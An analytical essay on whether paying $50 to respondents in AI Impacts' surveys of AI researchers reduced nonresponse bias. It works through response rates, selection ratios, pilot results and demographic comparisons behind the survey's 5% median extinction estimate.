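# Paying respondents in surveys of AI researchers to reduce nonresponse bias

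## Why AI Impacts paid researchers to answer

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks people who have recently published AI research about the future of artificial intelligence. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and was, as far as the organisers know, the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50.

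Many of the questions concern timing, such as when AI could fold laundry or write a bestselling novel. Some respondents also estimate the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), which is much the same idea applied to occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports that the combined 2023 forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

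The survey became famous for a figure about harm, though. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among those who answered in 2023, the median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

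People cite these numbers a lot. Tristan Harris, known for the film *The Social Dilemma*, cited the 2022 round three times in an April 2023 video, and again on NBC and in the New York Times. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, attacked him for it in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, partly because, by her count, he had presented the answers of 81 people as the view of half of all AI researchers. The 2023 results produced more headlines in January 2024, including Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*.

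Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Those are the views of a few people at one laboratory. A survey of thousands of published authors might show whether the rest of the field shares them, but only if the people who reply resemble the people who don't.

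The response rate, the share of invited people who answer, was 15% in 2023, counting only working email addresses. A survey's results can be wrong if the people who answer differ from those who don't, which is called nonresponse bias (Grace and colleagues call it participation bias), but a low response rate doesn't by itself make them wrong. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers are worried about AI. If half of the worried and a quarter of the unworried reply, 20 of the 35 replies, or 57%, come from worried people. If a quarter of each group replies, the response rate falls from 35% to 25%, but the share of worried people among the replies is 40%, which is correct.

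People can also start a survey and then skip questions or leave partway, which is called item nonresponse. But a question can also have few answers because AI Impacts puts most questions to a random fraction of respondents, to keep the questionnaire short. Weiss-Blatt noted that only 149 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered one of the extinction questions and 162 another, and she quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's remark that just 81 people had given a probability of 10% or higher. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a long set of replies to critics of the method, points out that a random fraction is still an unbiased sample of everyone who took part. Asking fewer people only makes the result noisier. People who quit before they reach a question could bias its results, however, because their reasons for quitting may be related to how they would have answered.

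### How the 2023 round reached people

AI Impacts began with the roughly 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The team searched those papers, other AI papers and other sources for email addresses, and found them for 20,066 people, or 92%. Each of them got a private link to the survey. This takes more work than posting a public link, but it lets the organisers see who didn't answer and look into how those people differ from those who did.

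The team first emailed an announcement to every address, on October 5 for a small pilot group and on October 10 for everyone else. The announcement invited questions, and the team discussed concerns with researchers who replied. The main invitation, sent on October 15, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for recipients to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. At least four reminders followed, the last on October 23, and the survey closed the next day. Researchers in the main group who never responded received six emails in two weeks.

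After a pilot in which offering $50 brought in substantially more replies, AI Impacts decided to offer it to everyone. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the pay comes to nearly $190 an hour. An outside firm handled the payments, and the payment options depended on the respondent's country, which the organisers determined from the IP address. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists a gift card, a prepaid Mastercard and a donation to one of 15 charities.

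The payment firm barred some participants from receiving any reward, and the invitation warned that in some countries only the donation would be available. A donation probably persuades fewer people to respond than cash does, so any effect the incentive had on the mix of respondents was presumably smaller in those countries.

### What the money was for

The obvious reasons to spend fifteen minutes on an unpaid survey are interest in the subject and a wish to be heard on it, and both tend to go with having opinions about it. A researcher who has worried about AI for years may answer gladly, while a colleague who has never thought about it deletes the email. Fifty dollars is worth about the same to both of them, so if enough people respond for the money, the respondents should be more representative of the researchers invited.

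Grace and colleagues wanted to raise the response rate by means that would attract "broad participation not particularly correlated with opinion". Their first example is payment, followed by the advance notice and the reminders. By "not particularly", they claim only that money has less to do with a person's views on AI than other motives for responding do, not that it is neutral.

Paul Christiano, who had previously led alignment at OpenAI, commented on the survey results when AI Impacts posted them on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2024. He wrote that if pay is a large part of why people take the survey, their views have less effect on who takes it, but academics and junior employees become more likely to respond. That is a good trade as long as people's jobs and seniority are only weakly related to how dangerous they think AI is, but if the relationship is strong, paying respondents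 replaces one bias with another.

Some people will not respond even for $50. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which he doesn't think every AI researcher takes for granted. His reason for refusing is related to his opinion on what the survey measures, and refusals of this kind cause nonresponse bias. The number of other people who refused for such reasons matters much more than his own refusal.

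### The bill, and who paid it

A Forum commenter, lilly, put the payments to respondents at $138,000. That is 2,778 respondents times $50, rounded down, and it excludes the payment firm's fees and the researchers' time. It is best read as an upper limit on the payments, since it seems unlikely that every respondent collected, given the restrictions. Grace later used round numbers, speaking of "$100k" and of the misery of sending $50 to 2,000 people across many countries and banking situations.

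Another commenter compared that sum with the $70,000 to $100,000 that the research organisation Rethink Priorities reportedly spends on an average in-depth project, and guessed that the survey, with staff time included, cost two or three times as much. lilly doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate could justify such a sum. Christiano thought it easily could, because people cite researchers' views in arguments over policies with trillions of dollars at stake.

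The money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both have ties to people who take the risk of extinction from AI very seriously. Open Philanthropy also promotes effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with the resources available and has turned much of its attention to AI. Some critics doubt the results because of these connections. Weiss-Blatt, writing about the 2022 round, listed AI Impacts' backers and quoted Grace's view that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". Scientific American reported in January 2024 that some researchers suspected effective altruism had influenced how the survey framed its questions about extinction.

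Grace agrees that it is generally reasonable to worry about a source of funding. But she says that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that a lot of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents. She writes that it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias if raising the money obliged you to create bias. She concedes that the spending would also make sense for a team that only wanted to look unbiased. She says that in practice the team weighs a visible reduction in bias against the effort it takes, and doesn't think about funders much.

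That is a fairly persuasive defence against the charge of manipulating the results for a funder. It is a weaker defence against the suspicion about framing, because people who already find extinction plausible may write questions that treat it as plausible, even without pressure from a funder. Paying respondents cannot correct for that. In response, Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that beliefs within AI Impacts are "more all over the place than people think". Funding can also affect nonresponse more directly, since a researcher who distrusts the backers can look up the names and affiliations in the invitation and ignore the survey, whatever it pays.

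### Did the unworried stay away?

Critics think the payment failed to bring in the researchers who were less inclined to answer. lilly, commenting on the AI Impacts post, argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and would have given different answers if they had. If anything, the $50 makes the 15% response rate look worse, since other large surveys rarely pay that much and expert surveys often get a higher rate anyway. lilly gave the team credit for keeping the topic vague, but noted that medical journals such as *JAMA* ask for a response rate above 60%, and concluded that at 15% nobody can rule out a serious bias. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her own invitation because she doesn't generally answer strangers who email to ask her for more work. She told Scientific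 American that the people who do reply are more likely to be those who get little email or are "keen to have their voices heard", and so more junior. She is concerned more with respondents' seniority and eagerness than with whether they fear AI, but the payment was meant to reduce the influence of eager respondents.

Grace and Christiano accept that some bias remains and think it is probably modest. Grace says that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but that there are too few of them to shift the median much, and that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate from any survey. Roughly 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be about 20%. He considered that a significant revision, but comparable to the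 survey's other sources of error. He found a ratio of three implausible for an invitation that mentioned only progress in AI, and thought 1.5 more realistic. That would put the true share at around 30%, or at 50% if unworried researchers were the ones more likely to answer. He based this ratio on a general sense of how strongly such things tend to correlate, not on a study. lilly's premise that most researchers are unconcerned was no better supported. When Grace asked where it came from, lilly cited conversations with two friends who are computer science professors. Christiano's own impressions of academic opinion agreed with the survey.

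## What payment can do to the bias, in theory and in experiments

Nonresponse bias depends on how many people don't answer and on how different they are from the people who do. For any average in a survey's results:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

The average for everyone invited combines the two groups' averages, weighted by group size. Subtracting it from the respondents' average gives the formula. The formula also works for percentages, since a percentage is an average of ones and zeros.

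About 40% of 2023 respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. If 30% of the nonrespondents would have done the same, then at a response rate of 15% the bias is the nonresponse rate times the gap between the groups, 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points. If a bigger payment raises the response rate to 25% and the gap stays at ten points, the bias falls to 7.5 points. So at response rates like these, collecting more answers reduces the bias very little by itself, and payment has to work mainly by narrowing the gap. Nobody can observe the gap, because the nonrespondents didn't answer.

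We can still calculate the range in which the true share of concerned researchers must lie. At a 15% response rate, the concerned respondents make up 6% of everyone who received the survey. The true share is therefore between 6%, if none of the other 85% are concerned, and 91%, if all of them are. At the 60% response rate that *JAMA* asks for, the range would be 24% to 64%. The wider range at 15% supports lilly's objection about that response rate. But the extremes are very unlikely, so the disagreement is about how much nonrespondents plausibly differ from respondents.

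### How strong the selection would have to be

In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano put this in terms of a selection ratio, which is how many times likelier concerned researchers are to respond than the rest. If s is the share of respondents who are concerned and r is the selection ratio, then:

true share = s ÷ (s + r × (1 − s))

With s at 40% and r at 3, that is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1.8), or about 18%. Christiano rounded this to 20%. The table below gives the result for other ratios, along with the response rates each group would need for the overall rate to be 15%.

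| Selection ratio | True share concerned | Response rate, concerned | Response rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 19.5% | 13% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1/1.5 | 50% | 12% | 18% |

The response rates make it easier to judge which ratios are believable. If only 10% of AI researchers are concerned, then 60% of the concerned ones must have answered an email from strangers about "the future of AI progress". If concerned researchers were instead 1.5 times as likely to respond as their colleagues, only about one in five of them answered, compared with one in eight of their colleagues.

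Christiano thought that even a ratio of 2 would be surprising, because it would imply "a very serious piranha problem". Statisticians use this term for the problem with believing that many factors each have a large effect on the same outcome. If opinions about risk could double someone's chance of responding, then presumably so could many other traits that are just as loosely connected to the survey, and they can't all have effects that large without interfering with each other. He also noted that response rates differed between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, by a factor of about 1.5 at most.

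I don't think either point settles it.

Opinions about the danger of AI are more closely related to the survey's subject than a person's employer is, so the demographic differences aren't an upper limit on the differences by opinion. The invitation didn't mention danger, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the emails linked to past rounds and included some of the organisers' names and affiliations, and that recipients were increasingly likely to know of the survey already. A ratio somewhat above 1.5 seems possible, but 6 does not.

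### More answers with the same bias

Payment reduces this bias if it brings the selection ratio closer to 1, but a higher response rate does not guarantee that. In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 researchers are concerned. Without payment, 12% of the concerned researchers and 6% of the others respond, so 30 of the 75 respondents (40%) are concerned, compared with 25% of all the researchers. The table, whose numbers are also invented, shows three ways in which the same researchers might react to an offer of money.

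| Effect of payment | Concerned who respond | Others who respond | Overall response rate | Concerned share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 12% | 6% | 7.5% | 40% |
| Adds 6 points to both rates | 18% | 12% | 13.5% | 33% |
| Multiplies both rates by 1.5 | 18% | 9% | 11.3% | 40% |
| Works better on the concerned | 20% | 8% | 11% | 45% |

The response rate rises in every case, but the bias falls in only one. When payment multiplies both rates by 1.5, the bias stays at 15 points because the two factors in the formula offset each other. The share of people who don't respond drops from 92.5% to 88.75%, but the gap between respondents and nonrespondents grows from 16.2 points to 16.9.

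The effect of payment on the bias depends on who the extra respondents are. When payment adds 6 percentage points to both response rates, it brings in 60 more people, 15 of whom are concerned. That is 25%, the same share as in the whole population, so the extra respondents reduce the bias. When payment multiplies both rates by the same factor, 40% of the extra respondents are concerned, the same share as among people who would have answered without payment. When payment works better on the concerned, they make up 57% of the extra respondents.

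It's not obvious which of these is closest to the truth. Some people will fill in a short form on any topic for $50, and they would raise the response rates of concerned and unconcerned researchers by about the same number of points. But money might mainly persuade people who were already half inclined to answer, and if interest in AI risk makes people half inclined, a larger share of concerned researchers will be in that group. An offer in an email also can't influence anyone who deletes the email unread. If unconcerned researchers do that more often, payment could make the bias worse.

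Because starting to pay respondents can change the bias, it can also distort comparisons between rounds. In the invented example, it could move the result from 40% to 33% without any researcher changing their mind. Christiano argued that nonresponse interferes less with tracking changes in opinion than with measuring opinion at a single moment. That is right if the bias stays about the same, because it then cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other.

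### The 2023 pilot

A randomised pilot persuaded AI Impacts to pay everyone. AI Impacts says it put all 20,066 email addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The pilot ran from October 11 to October 15, with one reminder on the 13th. Because the groups were random, a large difference in response between them is good evidence that the money caused it.

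Grace and colleagues write that the paid group had "substantially higher response rates", but neither this account of the pilot nor the one in their January 2024 preprint gives the rates or compares the two groups' answers. That comparison would show whether payment changed the mix of opinions. The team posted anonymised responses online, so other researchers could make the comparison if the data identify the pilot groups and the time of each response.

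A pilot of this size can show that payment raises response, which is what the team designed it to investigate, but not whether payment reduces bias. Suppose that 8% of the unpaid group and 12% of the paid group responded, or about 80 and 120 people. The four-point difference in response rates would be about three times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. But the margin of error on the difference between the groups in the share who are concerned would be about 14 points in either direction, so the team couldn't distinguish the fall from 40% to 33% in the invented example from chance.

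The final data can't fill the gap, because everyone, including the unpaid group, was later offered payment. By the end of the survey, the two pilot groups differed only in when they received the offer. The only answers given without an offer of payment are those the unpaid group sent in the first few days. Extending the offer ended the experiment, though it was fair to the unpaid group and probably raised the response rate.

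Continuing the randomized comparison on a larger scale would have been informative. If AI Impacts had offered payment to a random half of the 18,459 working addresses, and 15% of that half and 10% of the other half had responded, the margin of error on the difference in opinion between the two groups would have been about four percentage points. The survey would have received several hundred fewer responses than if everyone had been offered payment.

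For the claim that payment reduces bias, rather than just nonresponse, Grace and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Marinescu and colleagues, *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*. Employer reviews are similar to the survey in one way, since people with strong feelings about an employer have more reason to write a review, and a reward gives everyone else a reason too. But people know what a review will be about when they decide to write it, while the ESPAI invitation was deliberately vague, so the survey may have less of this kind of bias for payment to remove. AI researchers are also often well paid, and $50 may not tempt them much. The paper makes it more plausible that payment reduces bias, but it can't show how much bias payment removed in 2023.

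### The $100 offer

Paying more than $50 might not work better. When lilly suggested offering $100, Grace replied that the team had tried that "last year" and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". She wrote this in January 2024, but the accounts of the 2023 round mention only the $50 offer, so she probably meant the 2022 round. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes how the team selected and contacted people that year, but doesn't mention payment. Grace's comment also omits how many people received the $100 offer and whether it was compared with a smaller payment or none.

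lilly found it hard to believe that the offer had lowered the response rate and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Grace didn't answer in the thread. lilly was more willing to believe that $100 hadn't raised the rate much, both because the benefit of paying more seems to level off quickly and because AI researchers earn a lot.

The result for the $100 offer may be noise. In her later replies to critics, Grace describes testing different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations. She sent very few surveys at a time, changed other parts of the invitation as she went, and concentrated on the versions that seemed promising. She calls this "not a careful scientific experiment". Those remarks are not about the $100 offer, but if she tested it the same way, the result is weak evidence. Suppose she sent 100 invitations with the offer and 100 without it, and the offer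 raised the true response rate from 8% to 12%. The group with the offer would still have the lower response rate about one time in six.

The offer could also have put people off, because an email from a stranger promising $100 for 15 minutes' work looks a bit like a scam. Neither possibility conflicts with the 2023 pilot, since $50 can work better than no payment even if $100 works no better than $50.

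### Paying fewer people more

lilly's full proposal was to invite a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and pay them $100 each. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, pointed out that 4,000 payments of $100 would come to $400,000, which is more than the survey cost. lilly replied that only the people who respond get paid. Even if the response rate doubled to 30%, which lilly doubted, the payments would come to $120,000, less than the $138,000 that lilly had estimated for the actual survey.

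A smaller sample makes the results noisier, but only slightly for questions that everyone answers. With 1,200 respondents, the margin of error on a figure of 40% is just under three points, compared with just under two for the 2023 sample. A selection ratio of 1.5 produces a nine-point error, so a real reduction in bias would be worth the loss of a point of precision. The loss is more serious for questions that only some respondents see. Each of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey received around 250 estimates, and with 1,200 respondents that would fall to a little over 100.

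Doubling the response rate to 30% wouldn't guarantee a more accurate estimate either. If 40% of respondents were still concerned, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 12% to 82%, depending on the views of the 70% who didn't respond.

Christiano liked the idea of paying a smaller group more because he thought it could be a good way to measure the effects of nonresponse bias and might be more respectful of researchers' time. The measurement would work best alongside a randomly chosen group that gets the usual $50. Suppose that 15% of the $50 group respond and 40% of those respondents are concerned, while 30% of a $100 group respond and 35% of those respondents are concerned. Then about 30% of the extra people who responded because of the larger payment must be concerned. If everyone who still didn't respond resembles those extra people, the true share of concerned researchers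 is around 32%.

That last assumption is the weakest, because people who refuse $100 may be unlike people who refuse $50 but accept $100. Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he objected to the questions, and a larger payment might not have changed his mind. Still, an estimate based on people who needed persuading is better evidence than a guess about how strongly opinions and response rates usually correlate.

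The method also works only if the larger payment brings in many more respondents. If $100 raised the response rate from 15% to only 18%, a sample of 4,000 would yield 120 extra respondents. Even if only 25% of them were concerned, the overall share who were concerned would fall from 40% to 37.5%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. So Grace's experience with the $100 offer, if it holds up, is a problem for using larger payments to measure bias as well as to reduce it. But in 2025, Grace still named paying some respondents "much more than $50" and estimating the effect as something the team could do.

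## Who answered, and what their answers reveal

The survey can't show what nonrespondents think about AI, but their employers and publications are mostly public. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and searched for public data on each person. They made their best guess at each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia. They report four differences between respondents and nonrespondents.

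| Group | Presence among respondents | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common as among nonrespondents | Slightly more hopeful |
| Women | 66% as common as among nonrespondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited | Hardly at all |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited | Earlier HLMI and more risk, among those who did their undergraduate degree in Asia |

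The paper and the FAQ describe these ratios slightly differently. Grace writes in the FAQ that women took part at about 66% of the base rate, whereas the paper compares their share of respondents with their share of nonrespondents. This hardly matters, since women's response rate is 9.9% on the first reading and 10.4% on the second. It matters more that the paper gives the 84% for "people in Asia", while Grace gives it for people who did their undergraduate study there. Many researchers who studied in Asia now work elsewhere, and the differences in opinion are for place of study, so the low response rate and the unusual opinions may not belong to the same people.

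The ratios are also imprecise. If 8% of sampled respondents and 12% of sampled nonrespondents were women, the samples contained about 30 and 70 women, and the true ratio could be from about 45% to 100%. Wrong guesses about people's details would tend to make the two samples look more alike than they are, if the guesses were equally inaccurate for both.

### Which gaps could change the results

The gap is widest for industry researchers, but their answers were similar to academics'. Both groups gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. For an "extremely good" outcome, the median was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia. With more industry researchers, the survey's results would be slightly more optimistic about extremely good outcomes.

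Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, so including more of them would slightly lower the probabilities given to extinction and utopia. But only about one researcher in ten is a woman, and correcting for their underrepresentation would change the make-up of the sample by three or four percentage points.

The apparent underrepresentation of researchers who studied in Asia works against the critics' argument. Respondents who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median probability of extinction or something similar was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. They made up about 39% of the respondents in the paper's regional comparison of HLMI forecasts. If they really responded at 84% of the base rate, their true share is about 46%, and correcting for that would bring the HLMI forecast forward by a little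 under a year and make the survey's results on risk slightly more worrying.

The link between seniority and concern is less clear. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about the same as the 57.8% for all respondents. But in AI Impacts' breakdown by time in the field, the figure was 48% among people with 20 years or more, which puts their median below 5%. If these veterans rarely answered, the survey overstates concern somewhat. There probably aren't many of them, since the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years.

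A commenter on AI Impacts' forum post wanted the team to reweight the answers to correct for these gaps, but expected the effect to be small. That expectation seems right for the gaps the team measured.

Payment may have caused some of the gaps, since $50 matters more to a PhD student than to an engineer at a large AI company. In the same thread, lilly guessed that respondents are probably younger, more academic, and lower-paid than nonrespondents, and the comparison fits that guess. Just under 10% of industry researchers responded, compared with more than 15% of everyone else. That ratio is slightly higher than the 1.5 that Paul Christiano took as the upper end for demographic groups. But senior and industry researchers may just be busier, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations because AI Impacts eventually offered everyone the $50.

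### Why matching demographics isn't enough

Suppose that 31% of researchers are concerned about extinction, and that they are 1.5 times as likely to respond as their colleagues. If both figures are the same for men and women, for academics and industry staff, and in every country, respondents and nonrespondents will match on all of these demographic measures. The survey will still overestimate the share of researchers who are concerned, putting it at 40%.

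Comparing opinions across demographic groups has the same limitation. The 5% median for industry comes from the industry researchers who chose to answer, and those who ignored the invitation might have said 1%.

The team could have used data closer to opinion by checking the invitation list against the signatures on two widely signed 2023 public letters on AI safety, which Grace and colleagues mention. This would have shown whether signatories were more likely to respond. Not many researchers signed, and signing a letter isn't the same as giving extinction a 10% chance. But with 2,778 respondents and more than 15,000 nonrespondents to check, a large difference in response rates might well have been visible.

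### What people knew before they answered

The invitation emails described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", which could reduce bias only if recipients didn't guess that the survey asked about extinction. They could have guessed from the emails' links to past rounds, or from the names of some of the organisers and their affiliations with the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts.

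Grace doubts that many people followed these clues. The 2016 abstract, one of the documents behind the links, is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones, and the page on the 2022 round discusses risk only some way down. In 2024, four respondents mentioned her by name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. These comments suggest few respondents knew her, but they are little evidence about nonrespondents, since anyone who recognised her name and deleted the email left no comment.

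She also tried different senders in the informal 2022 trials described above. The invitations carried various combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and AI Impacts, or no affiliation. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were known for work on the dangers of advanced AI. All the combinations of logos got response rates of 8% to 9%, before reminders brought the total to about 17%. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone got an especially high rate, and Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute an especially low one. Grace attributes this to noise, and thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had notably encouraged people to take part.

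Even a careful version of this trial would have measured only the response rate, which can stay the same while the bias gets worse. For example, a MIRI logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones. To detect this, Grace would have had to compare the answers under each logo, and she would have learned very little from such small batches.

The expansion of the survey in 2023 is better evidence. Of the people who opened it that year, 42% had not published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts had sampled before, so they were less likely to have been invited previously. Their HLMI forecasts differed from those of the NeurIPS and ICML authors by about three months, and Grace reports that answers on extinction were also similar. If familiarity with the survey were drawing in worried people, the NeurIPS and ICML authors should have looked more worried.

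Christiano thought it unclear whether publicity would make researchers who worry about AI more likely to respond, or those who don't. A researcher who is tired of reading that AI might kill everyone may welcome the chance to disagree.

### Who left, and when

Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything. Grace points out that they could see at most three pages of questions before the survey required an answer, and that only the third page mentions human extinction. Many probably left before reaching that page. She concludes that their leaving doesn't create much room for bias.

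If all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share who gave at least 5% from 57.8% to about 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. But it's very unlikely that all of them were unconcerned, since people also close surveys for unrelated reasons, such as a meeting starting. If 30% of them would have given at least 5%, the overall share would be about 53%.

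People who started answering almost always kept going. Of the 2,778 respondents, 95% finished, which apparently means they saw the last question. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The question people skipped most, about when AI could fully automate the job of AI researcher, still got answers from 90%. Everyone who saw the question about good and bad outcomes answered it, probably because the survey wouldn't let them continue otherwise.

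Grace considers a worst case for dropout, in which the 5% who didn't finish were the least concerned people and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the later extinction question. The true medians would then be at the current 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%. So item nonresponse can't explain the 5% median.

She also takes the low dropout as evidence about nonrespondents. If many people had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, more people should have quit when they reached those questions. That inference is reasonable but not strong. Unlike someone looking at an unopened email, a respondent who has already answered several pages and expects $50 has a reason to put up with a question they find silly.

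The main difficulty is that these checks miss everyone who never opened the survey, about 15,200 of the 18,459 people with working addresses (82%).

In 2024, AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link to say why they didn't want to take part. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them declined partly because they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. These were advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention going to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace says this could suggest that opinion accounts for about 10% of nonresponse, but she thinks this unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small even so.

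Suppose that 10% of nonrespondents refused for such reasons, that all of them would have answered below 5%, and that the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 57.8% to about 53%, which supports her. If two in twelve nonrespondents refused for such reasons, the share would fall to just under 50%. But twelve volunteers are too few to distinguish between these cases, since the confidence interval for two in twelve runs from about 2% to 48%. "No time" is also hard to interpret, as Grace notes, because people who gave that reason might have found the time if they were more worried.

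### Respondents who had thought little about it

The survey also asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey defined as having a particular interest in the topic. Grace uses this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety. Some of those researchers were certainly keen, since a handful of people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited.

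Enthusiasts of this kind can't account for the 5% median. Even if all of the 10.3% gave at least a 5% chance and AI Impacts excluded their answers, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%.

The figure is weaker evidence on whether interested people were more likely to respond, because nobody knows how common such interest is among nonrespondents. If 5% of nonrespondents have it, people with a particular interest were nearly twice as likely to respond as everyone else. People can also have opinions without a particular interest in the subject. About 40% of respondents said they had thought about it "a great deal" or "a lot", and "a lot" meant enough to have their own views.

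Grace's best argument concerns the 621 respondents who had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought, which meant at most that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for respondents as a whole. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. People who had barely considered a danger would be unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it, and they probably hadn't heard of the survey or its organisers either.

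This is good evidence that the headline number isn't due to respondents with strong worries about AI. It doesn't show that the 621 respondents are typical of all researchers who have thought little about the subject. Some researchers have thought little about it because they consider it nonsense, and they may be the most likely to ignore an email about the future of AI.

It is also unclear what a 5% from someone in this group means. The commenter who asked for reweighting guessed that many people write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". Christiano thought respondents' lack of thought made the survey much harder to interpret than nonresponse did, though he didn't think it made the results useless.

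### How firm the 5% median is

The median is a coarse measure here because so many people answered around 5%. About 20% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance but less than 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5. A group's median can therefore stay at 5% while its opinions shift a good deal. So it isn't very surprising that industry and academia, Asia and North America, and people who had thought more and less all have a median of 5% on this question.

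But the median isn't far from the edge. The 57.8% who gave at least 5% are only eight points more than half. Grace and colleagues don't calculate how much selection it would take to remove that margin, but Christiano's selection ratio can be applied to their figures, with the line drawn at 5% instead of 10%:

| Selection ratio | Response rate, those giving 5% or more | Response rate, those giving less | True share giving 5% or more |
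|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 58% |
| 1.2 | 16% | 14% | 53% |
| 1.4 | 17% | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 12% | 48% |
| 2 | 21% | 11% | 41% |

The true median would be under 5% if 17% of the more concerned researchers responded and 13% of the others. That difference, a ratio of about 1.4, is smaller than the one between academia and industry. Grace calls it "highly implausible" that people strongly motivated by the risk of extinction produced the 5% result, and the answers of the low-thought group support her. But a ratio of 1.4 only requires that people who find the future of AI a bit alarming are slightly more willing to answer questions about it.

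The median wouldn't fall very far. At least 64% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero, so even if researchers who would answer zero were less likely to respond, the selection ratio would have to be nearly 1.8 for the median to reach zero. With a ratio of 1.5, the median would probably be a few percent.

Grace relies on answers from people who had thought less about the subject. Those answers are to the questions that ask directly about extinction or disempowerment, not the one about "extremely bad" outcomes, though this group's median on that question was also 5%. The direct questions drew higher answers, with means between 14% and 19% compared with 9%, so it would probably take stronger selection in who replied to change their medians. On either type of question, Grace's check would miss a mild difference between the people with little prior interest who replied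 and those who didn't, because she can only examine the ones who replied.

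## Response rates and results in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts got the same 5% median in 2016 and 2022 as in 2023, though the earlier surveys were smaller and recruited people on different terms. Comparing the rounds is unlikely to give even a rough idea of the effect of the $50 payment in 2023, because the 2016 survey also offered money and payment in 2022 is undocumented.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
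|---|---|---|---|
| Authors invited from | NIPS (now NeurIPS), ICML | NeurIPS, ICML (a random half) | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| Number invited | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 working addresses |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21.5% | 17.3% | 15.0% |
| Respondents who finished | Not reported | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |
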